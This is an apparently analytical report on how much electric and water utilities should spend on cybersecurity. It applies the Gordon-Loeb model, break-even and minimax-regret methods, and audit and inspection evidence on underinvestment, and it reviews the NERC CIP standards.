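To prove this, let z* be the best budget and R the expected loss that remains after spending it. The last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is a fraction 1/R of the remaining loss, and every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. The expected loss before any spending was therefore at least R × e^(z*/R). The best budget is then at most k × e^(−k) of that original loss, where k = z*/R, and k × e^(−k) is never larger than 1/e.

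The ceiling can fail when security can only be bought in large pieces. Suppose the only useful measure is to rebuild the control network for $20 million a year, which would lower the chance of the $3.7 billion blackout from 1% to 0.3%. The rebuild would cut the expected loss by $25.9 million, so it is worth buying even though it costs 54% of the expected loss without it. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their result assumes the company already has some security in place and so faces no new fixed costs.

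Gordon and Loeb left open whether 37% of the expected loss was a universal limit on worthwhile spending. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives counterexamples that need no fixed costs. One formula meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions, yet its best budget is almost 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing one technical condition on how smoothly the probability of a breach falls can push the share close to 100%. For example, suppose every million spent removes the same amount of risk until $36 million removes all of it. If the expected loss is $37 million, the company should spend the whole $36 million.

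Willemson also objected that there is no reason to think any of Gordon and Loeb's formulas describes a real system. This is the more serious problem for a regulator, since the best budget depends on the shape of the curve and utilities have little data on it. The ceiling is still useful as a first check, because a utility that asks for more than 37% of the expected loss should be able to say which large, indivisible item accounts for the excess. But the ceiling is a poor target, because the best budget is often far below 37% and can be zero.

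### When attackers respond

Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed, but real attackers react to defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who also decides how much to invest. The best defensive budget is then higher than Gordon and Loeb's for a wide range of initial vulnerabilities, and it can approach the whole potential loss L. In the Chicago case that would mean billions of dollars, so this result is more useful as evidence against relying on the 37% ceiling than as a guide to setting a budget.

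*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models what happens when attackers and defenders both invest in AI. The attacker's AI raises the chance of a breach whether or not the defender has invested, and it makes the defender's investment less effective (in Gordon and Loeb's terms, v rises and α falls). As the defender spends more, the attacker gains more from finding ways around the defenses, and so has reason to invest more too. Defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses, but Bono argues that this only reduces the problem, because they still have to turn each discovery into a safe change to a working system.

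In Bono's model, under fairly general conditions, attacker and defender settle at a stable level of spending rather than escalating endlessly. Attacks soon stop being profitable if the attacker's AI does little to erode defenses, but both sides keep spending heavily if it does a lot. The model is not based on data, so a regulator cannot use it to predict which outcome will occur.

### Losses that fall on others

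The budget so far is the one best for customers, who bear the loss. A utility deciding for itself would count only its own share. At ComEd's 240,000 MWh a day and 15 cents per kWh, three days of lost sales would come to about $108 million, or 3% of the $3.7 billion. Repairs might bring ComEd's share to 5%.

If the company bears 5% of the loss, its expected loss is $1.85 million a year instead of $37 million. With α at 0.2, αvL is 0.37. Because this is below 1, the company's best budget is zero, even if AI doubles the threat and raises αvL to 0.74. At the original threat level, the company would start to spend only if it bore more than about 13.5% of the loss, and at 50% it would spend $4.6 million.

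Economists call the other 95% an externality, a loss that falls on people other than the one who decides how much to spend. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou added externalities to the model in 2015, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains. They replace the company's private loss with the total loss to society, and the same ceiling then applies to the larger figure:

Best budget for society ≤ 37% × v × (private loss + external loss)

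In the Chicago case, the ceiling rises from about $0.7 million to $13.6 million when customers' losses are counted. This calculation has the same weaknesses as the original ceiling, but it shows how much the ceiling depends on whose losses are included. A commission that counts customers' losses can approve a budget that the company would not choose, though a state commission may still leave out losses in neighboring states.

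One company's spending may also help or harm other utilities. *The economic perspective on cybersecurity* (Vallette d'Osia, Ragazzi and Finardi, 2025) describes how companies on a shared network can hold back on spending because each expects to benefit from the others' protection. They may also hold back because the network is only as secure as its least protected member, so careful spending by one company achieves little if the rest are careless.

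Better defenses at one utility can also send attackers to its neighbor, which gives each company a reason to spend more just to avoid being the easiest target. Bono argues that companies therefore overspend on their own defenses and underspend on sharing information about attacks, which helps everyone, though he says he has not formally derived the conclusion about overspending. In his model, if what a defender learns from an attack on one system helps it detect attacks on all the others, the attacker gains nothing from having more systems to try. The overspending argument probably applies better to criminals choosing among hundreds of similar companies than to a foreign government that wants to black out a particular city.

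### Choosing without a trusted probability

All of these budgets depend on v, which ranges from about 0.03% to 1.6% a year for a large utility. With L at $3.7 billion and α at 0.2, the best budget is zero at the bottom of that range and $12.2 million at the top.

In California, SoCalGas (2025), a gas utility that reports on this risk together with its sister electric company, included cybersecurity in its filing because an attack could seriously affect reliability, although state rules did not require it. An earlier SoCalGas workpaper used a yearly probability of 2%. The utility started with the upper bound from the Lloyd's scenario, which is once in 200 years, or 0.5% a year, and assumed that the risk grows by 27% a year. At that rate, the probability reaches 2% in about six years and 8% in about twelve. Most of the estimate therefore comes from the assumed growth rate.

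Kallay, Letendre and colleagues (2021) found in *Application of a Standard Approach to Benefit-Cost Analysis for Electric Grid Resilience* that utilities and regulators almost never express resilience benefits in dollars, and that regulators can hesitate to approve resilience spending as a result. Some ways of deciding how much to spend rely less on a single probability.

#### Break-even probability

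The break-even probability, at which a program just pays for itself, takes one division:

Break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ loss avoided

Suppose a program costs $6 million a year and would stop half of the attacks that would otherwise cause the $3.7 billion blackout. It would avoid an average loss of $1.85 billion per attack, so it breaks even if the probability of such an attack is 0.32% a year, or about once in 310 years.

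The comparison with the true risk is easy for some programs. An equally effective program that costs $0.5 million a year breaks even at 0.027%, below the whole plausible range, so the regulator can approve it. One that costs $35 million a year breaks even at 1.9%, above the range, so the regulator can refuse it. The $6 million program breaks even within the range, so this method can't settle whether to approve it.

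The method still requires a judgment about probability, but people may find it easier to say whether an attack is likelier than once in 310 years than to estimate its probability from scratch. A more serious problem is that the answer depends on the loss, and a utility can choose a frightening one. With the $243 billion loss in the Lloyd's scenario, the $6 million program would break even if such an attack were expected about once in 20,000 years. The probability has to be for the same event as the loss, and a 15-state blackout is much less likely than a blackout of one region.

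A commission that reviews programs one at a time could also count the same savings twice and approve several programs that are not worth buying together. If one program has already halved the risk, a second identical program removes only half of what is left, so its break-even probability doubles to 0.65%.

#### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 as a rule for choosing between options when the probabilities of the outcomes are unknown. An option's regret is how much more it turns out to cost than the best option would have. The decision-maker finds the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option where it is smallest.

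Suppose a regulator believes only that the yearly chance of the $3.7 billion blackout is between 0.1% and 1.6%, and is considering budgets of zero, $6 million and $12 million. With α at 0.2, the total costs, meaning spending plus remaining expected loss, are as follows in millions of dollars:

| Budget | Total cost if the chance is 0.1% | Total cost if it is 1.6% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
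| 0 | 3.7 | 59.2 | 29.8 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 13.1 | 29.4 | 9.4 |

The rule selects the $6 million budget, which is not a very large mistake whether the risk turns out to be low or high. If the risk is low, the utility will have wasted $4 million a year, and if it is high, the $12 million budget would have saved another $3.5 million.

The result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the regulator accepts that the risk could be as high as 5%, the regret from the $6 million budget rises to almost $24 million and the rule favors a $12 million budget. So the regulator still faces a dispute about probability, now over the highest believable value.

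The rule can also give inconsistent answers, because adding an option that the regulator would reject can change which budget it chooses. Suppose a vendor offers a system that costs $19 million a year and removes the risk entirely. Its largest regret is $15.3 million, so the regulator would not choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of the $6 million budget to $13.9 million and that of the $12 million budget to $10.4 million, so the regulator would now choose $12 million. The rule is therefore better for checking how bad a mistake could be than for choosing a budget automatically.

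#### Extra weight on catastrophes

Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral decision-maker, for whom a 1% chance of losing $3.7 billion is no worse than a certain loss of $37 million. They say this is unrealistic for catastrophic losses and that they did not intend the model for national or public assets. A regional power grid is such an asset, so a regulator may want to give the worst outcomes extra weight.

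Suppose nine in ten successful attacks would cost $1 billion each and the rest would cost $28 billion each. The average loss is $3.7 billion, and the best budget is still $8.6 million. If the regulator counts each dollar of the $28 billion loss twice, the average rises to $6.5 billion and the best budget to $13 million. If the regulator plans only for the typical $1 billion attack, the best budget falls to $2.1 million.

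The last figure shows why a planner needs the whole range of losses, even without giving any of them extra weight. CPUC's *Phase 4 Decision* (2025) now requires California utilities to present the consequences of each risk as a probability distribution. They must also show four budget scenarios, including ones at 85% and 90% of their forecast costs, so the commission can see what the last part of the money buys. Earlier CPUC decisions required cost-benefit ratios and covered how to treat rare, severe events.

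The argument for giving very large losses extra weight is that they do more harm per dollar than small ones. A family can absorb the cost of spoiled food but not a month without wages, and a region may not have enough crews or spare transformers to recover from widespread damage. But there is no agreed way to choose the weight, and customers have to pay for the spending that results. A regulator who gives losses from a cyberattack double weight should do the same for a hurricane or wildfire of the same size, which could raise bills considerably. If the weight is large enough, the most extreme scenario determines the whole budget, and that scenario usually has the least evidence behind it.

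Extra weight is most defensible when the regulator sets it in advance and applies it to every hazard. For most programs, the break-even probability is probably the best place to start, because anyone can check the arithmetic and see which decisions depend on the disputed number.

### Prevention or faster recovery

The formula v ÷ (αz + 1) covers only spending that makes a successful attack less likely, but a utility can also spend to shorten the outage. In the regional model, with the same doubled backup power, a three-day blackout of the Chicago area costs $3.7 billion and a one-day blackout costs $1.9 billion. Restoring power in one day instead of three therefore saves $1.8 billion. At a 1% yearly risk, that is worth $18 million a year, almost as much as halving the chance of the attack.

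Recovery and prevention partly replace each other. Suppose it costs $4 million a year to be able to restore power in one day. These are the results with α at 0.2, in millions of dollars a year:

| Choice | Prevention | Recovery | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 37.0 | 37.0 |
| Prevention only | 8.6 | 0 | 13.6 | 22.2 |
| Recovery only | 0 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
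| Both | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.7 | 18.5 |

Combining prevention with faster recovery costs almost the same as prevention alone and leaves a smaller expected loss. A successful attack does less damage when the utility can recover quickly, so the best prevention budget falls from $8.6 million to $4.7 million. The utility should spend on both prevention and recovery until the last dollar spent on each reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

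Recovery becomes more attractive if AI weakens defenses. At α = 0.025, no spending on prevention is worthwhile at a 1% risk, but the ability to restore power in a day is still worth $18 million, because crews who can switch substations by hand are useful no matter how the attackers got in. Some recovery investments, such as spare transformers, also help after storms.

But a utility cannot assume that it will recover quickly. The SoCalGas workpaper assumed that restoring power after a cyberattack would take at least 12 hours. A 2011 blackout in the Southwest lasted that long even though the operators' control software worked throughout. After an attack, staff would first have to clean and restore that software, or else bring the grid back by hand. Even a quick recovery would not prevent the harm done in the first hours.

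Faster recovery might discourage some attackers. In Majumdar and Chavan (2026), *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, a defender chooses how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing damage, and an attacker then decides how much effort to make. For a given amount of effort, faster repair shortens a break-in without making it less likely, but it also lowers what the attacker expects to gain. Depending on the costs, the defender may do best to spend on both, one or neither. The model covers attacks on AI systems. For power grids, the effect would depend on what the attacker wants. A government that hopes for a long blackout during a war would gain less from a short one, while a criminal who wants a ransom might give up sooner if the company can restore its systems without paying.

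The balance also depends on who pays for the damage. *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2015) models a software maker whose customers can also protect themselves. If the maker is liable for all the damage, it spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterward. In the model, a minimum security standard combined with partial liability corrects this. A utility's customers have fewer ways to protect themselves, so the result may not apply to utilities.

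Few utilities have compared prevention and recovery in dollars, even for storms. *Electric utility valuations of investments to reduce the risks of long-duration, widespread...* (2022) covers five states that had long blackouts and finds that most of the utilities did not estimate what customers would save. After Hurricanes Irma and Michael, the staff of Florida's utility commission recommended that utilities explicitly compare strengthening the grid with restoring it after a storm. In 2019 Florida Power & Light, the state's largest utility, still said it could not put a dollar value on the benefit to customers, and counted only the savings in its own restoration costs. This method assigns no value to a measure that restores power two days sooner without lowering those costs.

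## The evidence on underinvestment

A utility underinvests when another dollar of spending would reduce society's expected loss by more than a dollar. In the Chicago case, the best budget was $8.6 million a year. A utility that spent only $5 million would be underinvesting, because the sixth million would reduce the expected loss by about $1.7 million. One that spent $12 million would be overinvesting, because the last million would reduce the loss by only about $0.7 million.

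A broken rule, a small budget or a successful attack does not prove underinvestment, though people often infer it from these signs. A utility can break a rule by failing to file a form that might never have stopped an attack. It can also follow every rule and still underinvest if the rules leave out its weakest systems. A small budget may be right for a small town, where an outage costs millions of dollars rather than billions. Some attacks will succeed even against utilities that spend the right amount, because the best budget still leaves some risk.

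Convincing evidence of underinvestment would identify a measure that a utility did not buy, its cost, and the expected loss it would have prevented. Very little published evidence does this.

### What utilities spend

There appears to be no public data on what US utilities spend on cybersecurity. Utilities report their total costs to regulators, but security costs are mixed in with other spending on staff, software and equipment, and utilities are reluctant to publish details that might help an attacker.

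The nearest thing to a measurement is an assumption by Rosson, Rice and colleagues (2019), in *Incentivizing Cyber Security Investment in the Power Sector*, that power companies spend 0.4% of revenue on security. Consulting firms recommend that companies spend 3% to 7% of revenue on information technology, and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, suggests that companies typically spend 7% to 9% of their information technology budgets on security. Rosson and colleagues multiplied the midpoints, 5% and 8%, to get 0.4%. Neither range is specific to utilities, and both concern office computers, which the researchers used as a stand-in for operational technology. At that rate, the average power company with revenue under $50 million would spend $108,000 a year on security, and the average one with revenue over $500 million would spend $7.4 million.

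Rosson and colleagues then applied Gordon and Loeb's second formula to more than 200 power companies in 42 states, using outage records from 2013 to 2015. They put the yearly chance of an attempted attack at 90% and its chance of success at 44%, based on a survey of 556 organizations in finance, energy, transport and government in four countries. That implies a 40% yearly chance of a successful attack, about 25 times the highest plausible chance of an attack that causes an outage at a large utility. They also assumed that a company spending its whole security budget would cut the chance of success to 5%. They aimed to design cyber insurance, and their study cannot show whether real companies spend too little.

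Even an accurate average share of revenue would be a poor guide to whether a utility spends enough, because revenue does not measure risk. At 15 cents per kWh, customers in the Chicago area pay roughly $13 billion a year for electricity, and 0.4% of that is about $53 million. This is more than the $37 million expected loss from the three-day blackout, though the comparison is not exact because some of the $53 million would protect billing and customer records.

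### Whether spending reduces incidents

Another approach would be to check whether utilities that spend more have fewer incidents. No published study seems to have done this for utilities.

Simply comparing break-ins at utilities that spend more and less on security would mislead, because the utilities that attackers target most have the most reason to spend. Suppose 50 heavily targeted utilities each spend $4 million a year, which halves their yearly chance of a break-in from 20% to 10%. Another 50, which attackers mostly ignore, spend $1 million each and face a 2% chance. The first group would have about five break-ins a year and the second about one, even though the first group's spending halved its risk.

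Companies also spend more after an attack, so Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson separated what healthcare organizations invested before a breach from what they invested after one in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (2014). The earlier investments were associated with fewer security failures. Breaches are less likely to have caused this spending because it came first, but organizations that invest early may also be better run in other ways.

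Other research has the same weakness. Vallette d'Osia and colleagues describe a 2024 study of listed Australian companies in which those that disclosed more about their cybersecurity performed better. But successful companies may have more money for both security and reporting.

Comparing control centers just above and just below a threshold in the security rules might be a better test, but attacks that cause outages are too rare for it to work. Under the CIP standards, a control center that runs generators with a combined capacity of 1,500 MW or more must meet stricter requirements, as FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains. Attackers probably find control centers on either side of that threshold about equally attractive. But if a company's yearly chance of such an outage were 0.3% and the stricter rules halved it, 85 companies below the threshold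 would have about 2.6 outages in ten years and 85 above it about 1.3, a difference that luck could easily produce. Break-ins are more common, but companies with better monitoring detect more of them, so the careful companies would again look worse.

### The intrusion at Littleton

Without such studies, the case for underinvestment rests on individual break-ins, audits and inspections. The best-documented break-in was at Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility serving Littleton and Boxborough, Massachusetts. Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies link to the Chinese government, got in during February 2023, and the utility learned of it shortly before Thanksgiving, according to *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025) from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. The intruders were therefore inside for at most 295 days before the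 utility found out, so the usual figure of more than 300 days probably includes the time it took to remove them.

The security failure at Littleton does not clearly show that the budget was too small. The intruders used a flaw in the utility's firewall that had been public for about a year, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. INL reports that the utility relied on an outside company to update the firewall and dropped that company after the FBI revealed the break-in. Littleton was therefore already paying for firewall updates, which would have closed this route. It may have spent too little on checking its contractor's work, but a bigger equipment budget might not have helped.

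Accounts also differ on how close the intruders came to causing an outage. The security company Dragos, which helped remove them, reported in *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid* (2025) that they were moving between machines close to the operational technology. It listed the mixing of office and control traffic on one network among the utility's problems. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, credits the separation of office and control networks with keeping the intruders out of the control systems. Both could be right if the separation was partial. Dragos has a reason to stress the danger because it sells the monitoring system that Littleton bought.

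The break-even probability gives a rough idea of whether Littleton should have spent more. The two towns have about 16,000 residents, so at FEMA's $199 per person a one-day blackout would cost about $3.2 million. When the utility discovered the break-in, it was already installing Dragos's monitoring through a government-funded program of the American Public Power Association. That program has awarded more than $14 million for 78 projects at 32 utilities, an average of about $180,000 per project. Spread over five years, that is about $36,000 a year.

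If such a project halved the chance of a one-day blackout, it would be worth buying only if that chance was above about 2.3% a year, which is higher than the plausible range for a large utility. For a two-week blackout, at the same cost per day, the break-even probability falls to 0.16%, which is within the range. Whether the project is worth buying therefore depends on how long the attackers could have kept the power off. Crews in two small towns can probably switch their equipment by hand in much less than two weeks.

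This calculation includes only local losses. If Volt Typhoon cut off hundreds of small utilities on the same day, repair crews and spare parts would run short and each outage would last longer. Littleton's monitoring would then be worth more to the country than to the utility's own customers, but the town has no reason to budget for that extra value.

### Audits of the high-voltage grid

FERC staff have audited compliance with the CIP standards every year since fiscal 2016. They request documents, visit sites, interview employees and check samples of the evidence. Their latest report, released on October 13, 2026, covers audits from the fiscal year that ended in September. According to *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by the consulting firm Ampyx Cyber, the staff audited "several" unnamed companies. Most of what the companies had in place met the mandatory requirements, but some possible violations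 and security risks remained. FERC reached almost the same conclusion in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

These audits do not provide a compliance rate. FERC audited only "several" of the roughly 1,500 companies that the standards cover, and nothing suggests that it chose them at random.

The CIP standards rate computer systems as low, medium or high impact by how much their loss could harm the grid, and require more protection for higher ratings. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* describes two violations from the 2026 audits in which a parent company or shared contractor controlled generators for several operators from a single control center. The combined capacity called for a medium rating, but each operator had considered only its own share and rated its systems low. The 2025 audits found a similar problem with small generators. Some companies left them out when rating their control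 centers, although auditors had seen companies running more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes.

The 2026 audits also found solar, wind or battery plants that were selling power before their owners had rated the plants' computer systems. Some owners had not yet registered with NERC, and one operated above the size threshold for more than a year before registering. FERC's staff attributed these delays to owners who misunderstood, or did not know, when a plant counts as in commercial operation. The staff also noted that AI tools such as ChatGPT are spreading in networks that the standards cover, though companies generally controlled the tools' access.

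A company that rates its control center too low avoids the cost of the stricter rules, so it probably spends less than those rules intend. That is underinvestment only if the rules are worth their cost, which the audits do not test. FERC approved stronger requirements for low-rated sites in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), so it evidently thinks protection there has been too weak, but this is an expert judgment about risk, not a measurement of it. The audits also provide no evidence about utilities such as Littleton, which was too small for the CIP standards to apply.

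### Inspections of water systems

The evidence on water is more direct. Section 1433 of the Safe Drinking Water Act requires every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks, including cyberattack, and write an emergency plan. Each system must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done both, and must review the assessment and plan every five years. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) found that 19% of systems, which together served 40 million people, had not certified.

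A water system's certification does not guarantee that its assessment and plan are adequate. In a May 2024 enforcement alert, *Drinking Water Systems to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, EPA reported that over 70% of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of Section 1433. Some assessments and plans lacked whole sections. The alert does not give the number of inspections or explain how EPA chose the systems, so the rate could overstate how common violations are if inspectors targeted systems where they expected problems. EPA has kept checking compliance since then, but on a small scale. It evaluated compliance with Section 1433 in 179 checks in fiscal 2025, according to its *Increasing Compliance with Drinking Water Standards*, which does not report how many systems failed. The country has about 50,000 community water systems, though most are too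 small for Section 1433 to apply.

The security failures inspectors saw on site are better evidence of underinvestment than missing sections in plans, which are violations but may or may not make an attack more likely. Some systems had never changed the default passwords on their equipment, some used a single login for all staff, and some had not removed former employees' access.

These failures are cheap to fix. FEMA values a day of water service at $138 per person, so a one-day outage at a system serving 10,000 people would cost about $1.4 million. Suppose changing the passwords takes $500 worth of an employee's time. The work would pay for itself in a year if it cut the annual chance of a one-day outage by 0.04 percentage points, or about one in 2,800. FEMA's value is uncertain, but even at a quarter of it, the required reduction would be only about 0.15 points. Default passwords are often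 published in manuals, so changing them probably reduces the risk by more than that.

For *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems* (2024), the Inspector General's office ran a separate check of 1,062 larger systems, each serving at least 50,000 people. It used a passive scan, which examines what is visible from the internet without trying to break in. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 97 of the systems (9%) had critical or high-risk weaknesses and another 211 (20%) had medium or low-risk ones. The 97 systems served more than 26 million people.

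This is the best sample in the published evidence because the office set out to scan a whole size class. But the scan cannot show whether an attacker could get from a weak point to the pumps, and it misses problems inside the network, such as shared logins. It also does not measure repair costs, so the 9% is the share of systems with visible weaknesses, not the share that underinvest.

### Regulators' staff and exposed equipment

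In March 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, published a report on the security of local distribution networks. Of the six state commissions whose officials it interviewed, only three had dedicated cybersecurity staff. Some officials said they lacked the money to hire specialists or left security to the utilities, according to INL. E&E News' *Watchdog finds gaps in DOE grid hacking defenses* reports that none of the commissions GAO contacted had imposed mandatory cybersecurity standards.

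GAO selected the six states, so the finding does not mean that half of all commissions lack specialists. The finding is also more than five years old, and INL notes that some commissions have since set up dedicated offices or programs. More importantly, it is evidence about oversight, not spending. A commission without specialists might reject a useful program because it does not understand the risk, or approve a wasteful one because it cannot challenge the utility's account. GAO also found that distribution utilities and some states had taken steps to improve security, even though federal standards generally do not apply to distribution networks.

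Counts of equipment that anyone can reach over the internet are larger and harder to interpret. Besides the exposed solar management and industrial control systems described earlier, INL cites a count of more than 130,000 solar monitoring services. Many of these devices belong to households, factories or solar companies that no utility regulator oversees. A reachable device may also be well protected or control nothing important. To use these counts as evidence of underinvestment, a regulator would need to know how many of the devices belong to the utilities it oversees and what it would cost to take them off the public internet. This is easy to find out for a single utility, and it would be a good question to ask in a rate case.

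### Reasons to doubt that utilities underinvest

The main reason to doubt that utilities underinvest is the lack of reported US power outages caused by cyberattacks. In 2019 GAO reported that no cyberattack had caused one, and in 2021 it found no reported incident that had disrupted local distribution systems, according to SecurityWeek. If the true risk is near the bottom of the plausible range, a utility that turned down a new program might have been right. But intruders may be waiting inside other networks, as they were at Littleton.

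Some security spending also goes to paperwork that adds little protection. PolicyRisk's *Cyber Shields for Power Grid Get Routine Three-Year Extension* summarizes a 2026 notice in which FERC estimated that reporting and record-keeping under the CIP standards takes 833,369 hours and costs $64.4 million a year. That averages about 560 hours and $43,000 for each of 1,492 companies. The cost is about 1.6 cents per MWh of electricity used in the US, or less than 20 cents a year for an average home. So paperwork alone is not a large waste, although the estimate leaves out equipment and staff that companies pay for mainly to satisfy auditors.

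When the CIP standards first became mandatory, some companies reportedly preferred paying the fines to paying for compliance, according to Vallette d'Osia and colleagues. That could mean the required measures were poor value, but it is also what one would expect from companies that bear only a small share of their customers' losses, so it doesn't show whether they were underinvesting. The small number of applications for the extra returns that FERC offers on voluntary security spending is ambiguous for the same reason.

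Investor-owned utilities may also buy too many security devices and hire too few people to update them, because they earn a return on equipment but not on wages. Their total budgets could then look generous while known flaws went unfixed for a year.

### Large investor-owned utilities

The evidence of underinvestment is weakest for large investor-owned utilities. FERC's auditors keep finding that most of the required protection is in place, and the misrated control centers are a narrow gap. The argument that these utilities underinvest is mostly theoretical, based on the fact that an outage would cost customers billions and the company would bear perhaps 5% of that. This is a good reason for regulators to check, but it does not show that any particular company spends too little. These utilities may also protect their high-voltage systems well and their local networks badly, since auditors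 look mainly at the high-voltage systems.

### Municipal utilities and cooperatives

Small public and cooperative utilities probably underinvest in routine work, such as installing updates and checking contractors. The direct evidence is only one case, Littleton, but it fits INL's view that many small utilities lack the money or expertise for security. AI strengthens the argument for this work because attackers now find known flaws much faster than in 2023. Expensive monitoring at each small utility is harder to justify because the losses in one town may be too small. Sharing a monitoring service among many small utilities would lower the cost for each, and an outside grant can be reasonable where much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere.

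### Water systems

The evidence of underinvestment is strongest for water systems, because inspectors found them without protections that cost almost nothing. Leaving a default password on a pump controller would be justified only if the estimated risk were very low. This evidence supports spending on basic protections, but it doesn't justify large budgets. A water system that has fixed its passwords and remote access still needs to compare the costs and benefits separately before it rebuilds its control network.

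## Mandatory security and reliability standards

A regulator can judge each utility's security budget separately, or it can set a minimum that every utility has to meet. A minimum suits cheap measures such as changing default passwords, because almost every utility should take them. For more expensive measures, it is hard to choose one level for hundreds of different companies.

For power plants, electricity regulators set a target for how often supply may fall short of demand, and an analyst can check that target against the value of lost load (VOLL). For cybersecurity, they mostly list the controls that companies must have, without estimating how much risk remains.

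### A target for supply shortfalls

Power plants break down and demand varies with the weather, so a grid needs spare capacity. Each extra plant makes shortfalls rarer, but customers pay for it even in years when nobody needs it.

Suppose one more megawatt of capacity costs C a year, and supply falls short for H hours a year. In each of those hours, the extra megawatt delivers one megawatt-hour that customers would otherwise have lost, so it is worth H × VOLL a year. Adding capacity pays as long as H × VOLL is more than C. Each addition reduces H, so eventually the two become equal, and the grid has enough:

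Efficient shortfall hours = yearly cost of new capacity ÷ VOLL

The formula ignores fuel, which costs very little compared with the VOLL. C should be the plant's cost minus any profit it makes at other times. Gordon and Loeb's rule for security budgets has the same logic, since spending should stop when another dollar saves less than a dollar.

Britain used this formula to set its standard. In 2013 the government estimated that a new plant for peak hours would cost about £47,000 per MW a year. Dividing that by a VOLL of £17,000 per MWh gives 2.8 hours, and the government settled on three hours of expected shortfall a year. The £17,000 is probably high, and at half that VOLL the efficient standard would be about 5.5 hours. A shortfall does not necessarily cause blackouts, because the grid operator can first lower the voltage slightly or call for emergency imports.

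Most American planners use a much older rule, "one day in ten years", which nobody derived from a VOLL. The rule has two readings. With new capacity at $100,000 per MW a year, running the formula backward gives the VOLL that would justify each:

| Reading of the rule | Shortfall hours per year | Implied VOLL per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours of shortfall in ten years | 2.4 | About $42,000 |
| One four-hour shortfall in ten years | 0.4 | $250,000 |

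Planners mostly use the stricter reading. At the ICE Calculator's values for a four-hour outage, with businesses using 60% of the electricity, the VOLL is about $45,000 per MWh. At that value, the looser reading is close to efficient. The stricter one makes sense only if lost power is worth more than five times as much. One argument for it is that the VOLL leaves out deaths, and shortfalls tend to come in extreme heat or cold, when outages are most dangerous. But a grid operator can limit the damage by choosing whom to disconnect. If it could cut off only homes, whose VOLL is about $3,900 per MWh, the efficient standard would be about 26 hours of shortfalls a year.

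### Why an attack breaks the calculation

Planners estimate shortfall hours by assuming that plants mostly break down independently. Suppose a grid has 20 plants of 500 MW, each plant is out of service 5% of the time, and demand is 8,000 MW. Supply falls short when five or more plants are out, which happens about 0.26% of the time. A twenty-first plant cuts that to 0.04%, so spare capacity protects very well against ordinary breakdowns.

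An attacker who finds a flaw in control software that half the plants share could stop ten of them at once. If breakdowns were independent, the chance of finding ten or more plants out at any moment would be about one in 90 million, so this event is practically impossible in the planner's model. The attack leaves the grid 3,000 MW short, and one more plant would cover at most 500 MW of that. Riding out the attack with spare capacity alone would take 32 plants instead of 20, and the extra 6,000 MW would cost $600 million a year, almost certainly more than fixing the software.

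Severe weather can stop many plants at once, as it did in Texas in 2021. A yearly average also does not distinguish many short shortfalls from one long one. A 1% yearly chance of a 72-hour shortfall adds only 0.72 hours to the average, well within the 2.4-hour target, although three days without power would cost a large city billions of dollars. The target also covers only the supply from power plants, so it leaves out an attack on a control center, which can cut off customers while plenty of plants are ready to run.

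A regulator could in theory set a similar target for attacks, such as at most a 0.1% chance of an outage each year, but nobody could check whether a utility met it. A utility whose true yearly risk was 1%, ten times the limit, would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without an outage. Regulators therefore check for security controls.

### What the CIP standards require

The CIP standards currently bind about 1,670 US companies, which must rate their computer systems as high, medium or low impact. FERC (2026) described the three tiers in a June request to renew the standards' record-keeping requirements:

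| Impact rating | What the systems run | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large control centers | Almost all of the standards |
| Medium | Smaller control centers, the highest-voltage lines, large substations and power plants | Most of the standards |
| Low | Everything else on the high-voltage grid | A short list in one standard, CIP-003 |

The standards generally apply to equipment at 100 kilovolts or more. Within that scope, they cover computers whose loss or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. For high- and medium-impact systems, companies must vet and train staff, protect the boundary around control networks, install software updates, check suppliers and write recovery plans.

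The tiers are a rough cost-benefit test, because they require more spending where an outage would do more harm. But they mostly rate each site by the harm from losing it alone. Thirty solar farms of 60 MW each could all have low-impact systems, yet losing them together would remove 1,800 MW. That is more than the 1,500 MW at which a control center for generators has to meet the stricter rules.

### What the standards leave out

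A commonly quoted 2014 estimate is that the CIP standards cover only 10% to 20% of the grid's assets. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as an asset. Neighborhood substations and local lines greatly outnumber control centers, so the standards can exclude most of the equipment and still cover the parts whose loss would do the most damage.

NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) found, however, that the stronger protections for high- and medium-impact systems cover a smaller share of the grid than they did a decade ago. Large plants are closing, and many small solar, wind and battery sites are replacing them. Perhaps nearly all the new sites allow remote access, often by outside firms that the standards do not bind.

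The roadmap also describes gaps in the standards. Companies must use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password, for remote access to high- and medium-impact systems, but the standards only suggest it for low-impact systems. Companies must protect data that passes between control centers, but not data between a control center and its substations or power plants, which may travel unencrypted over phone companies' networks. Salt Typhoon, a state-backed hacking campaign, has broken into such networks. Large data centers, car chargers and firms that control thousands of home batteries also fall outside the standards.

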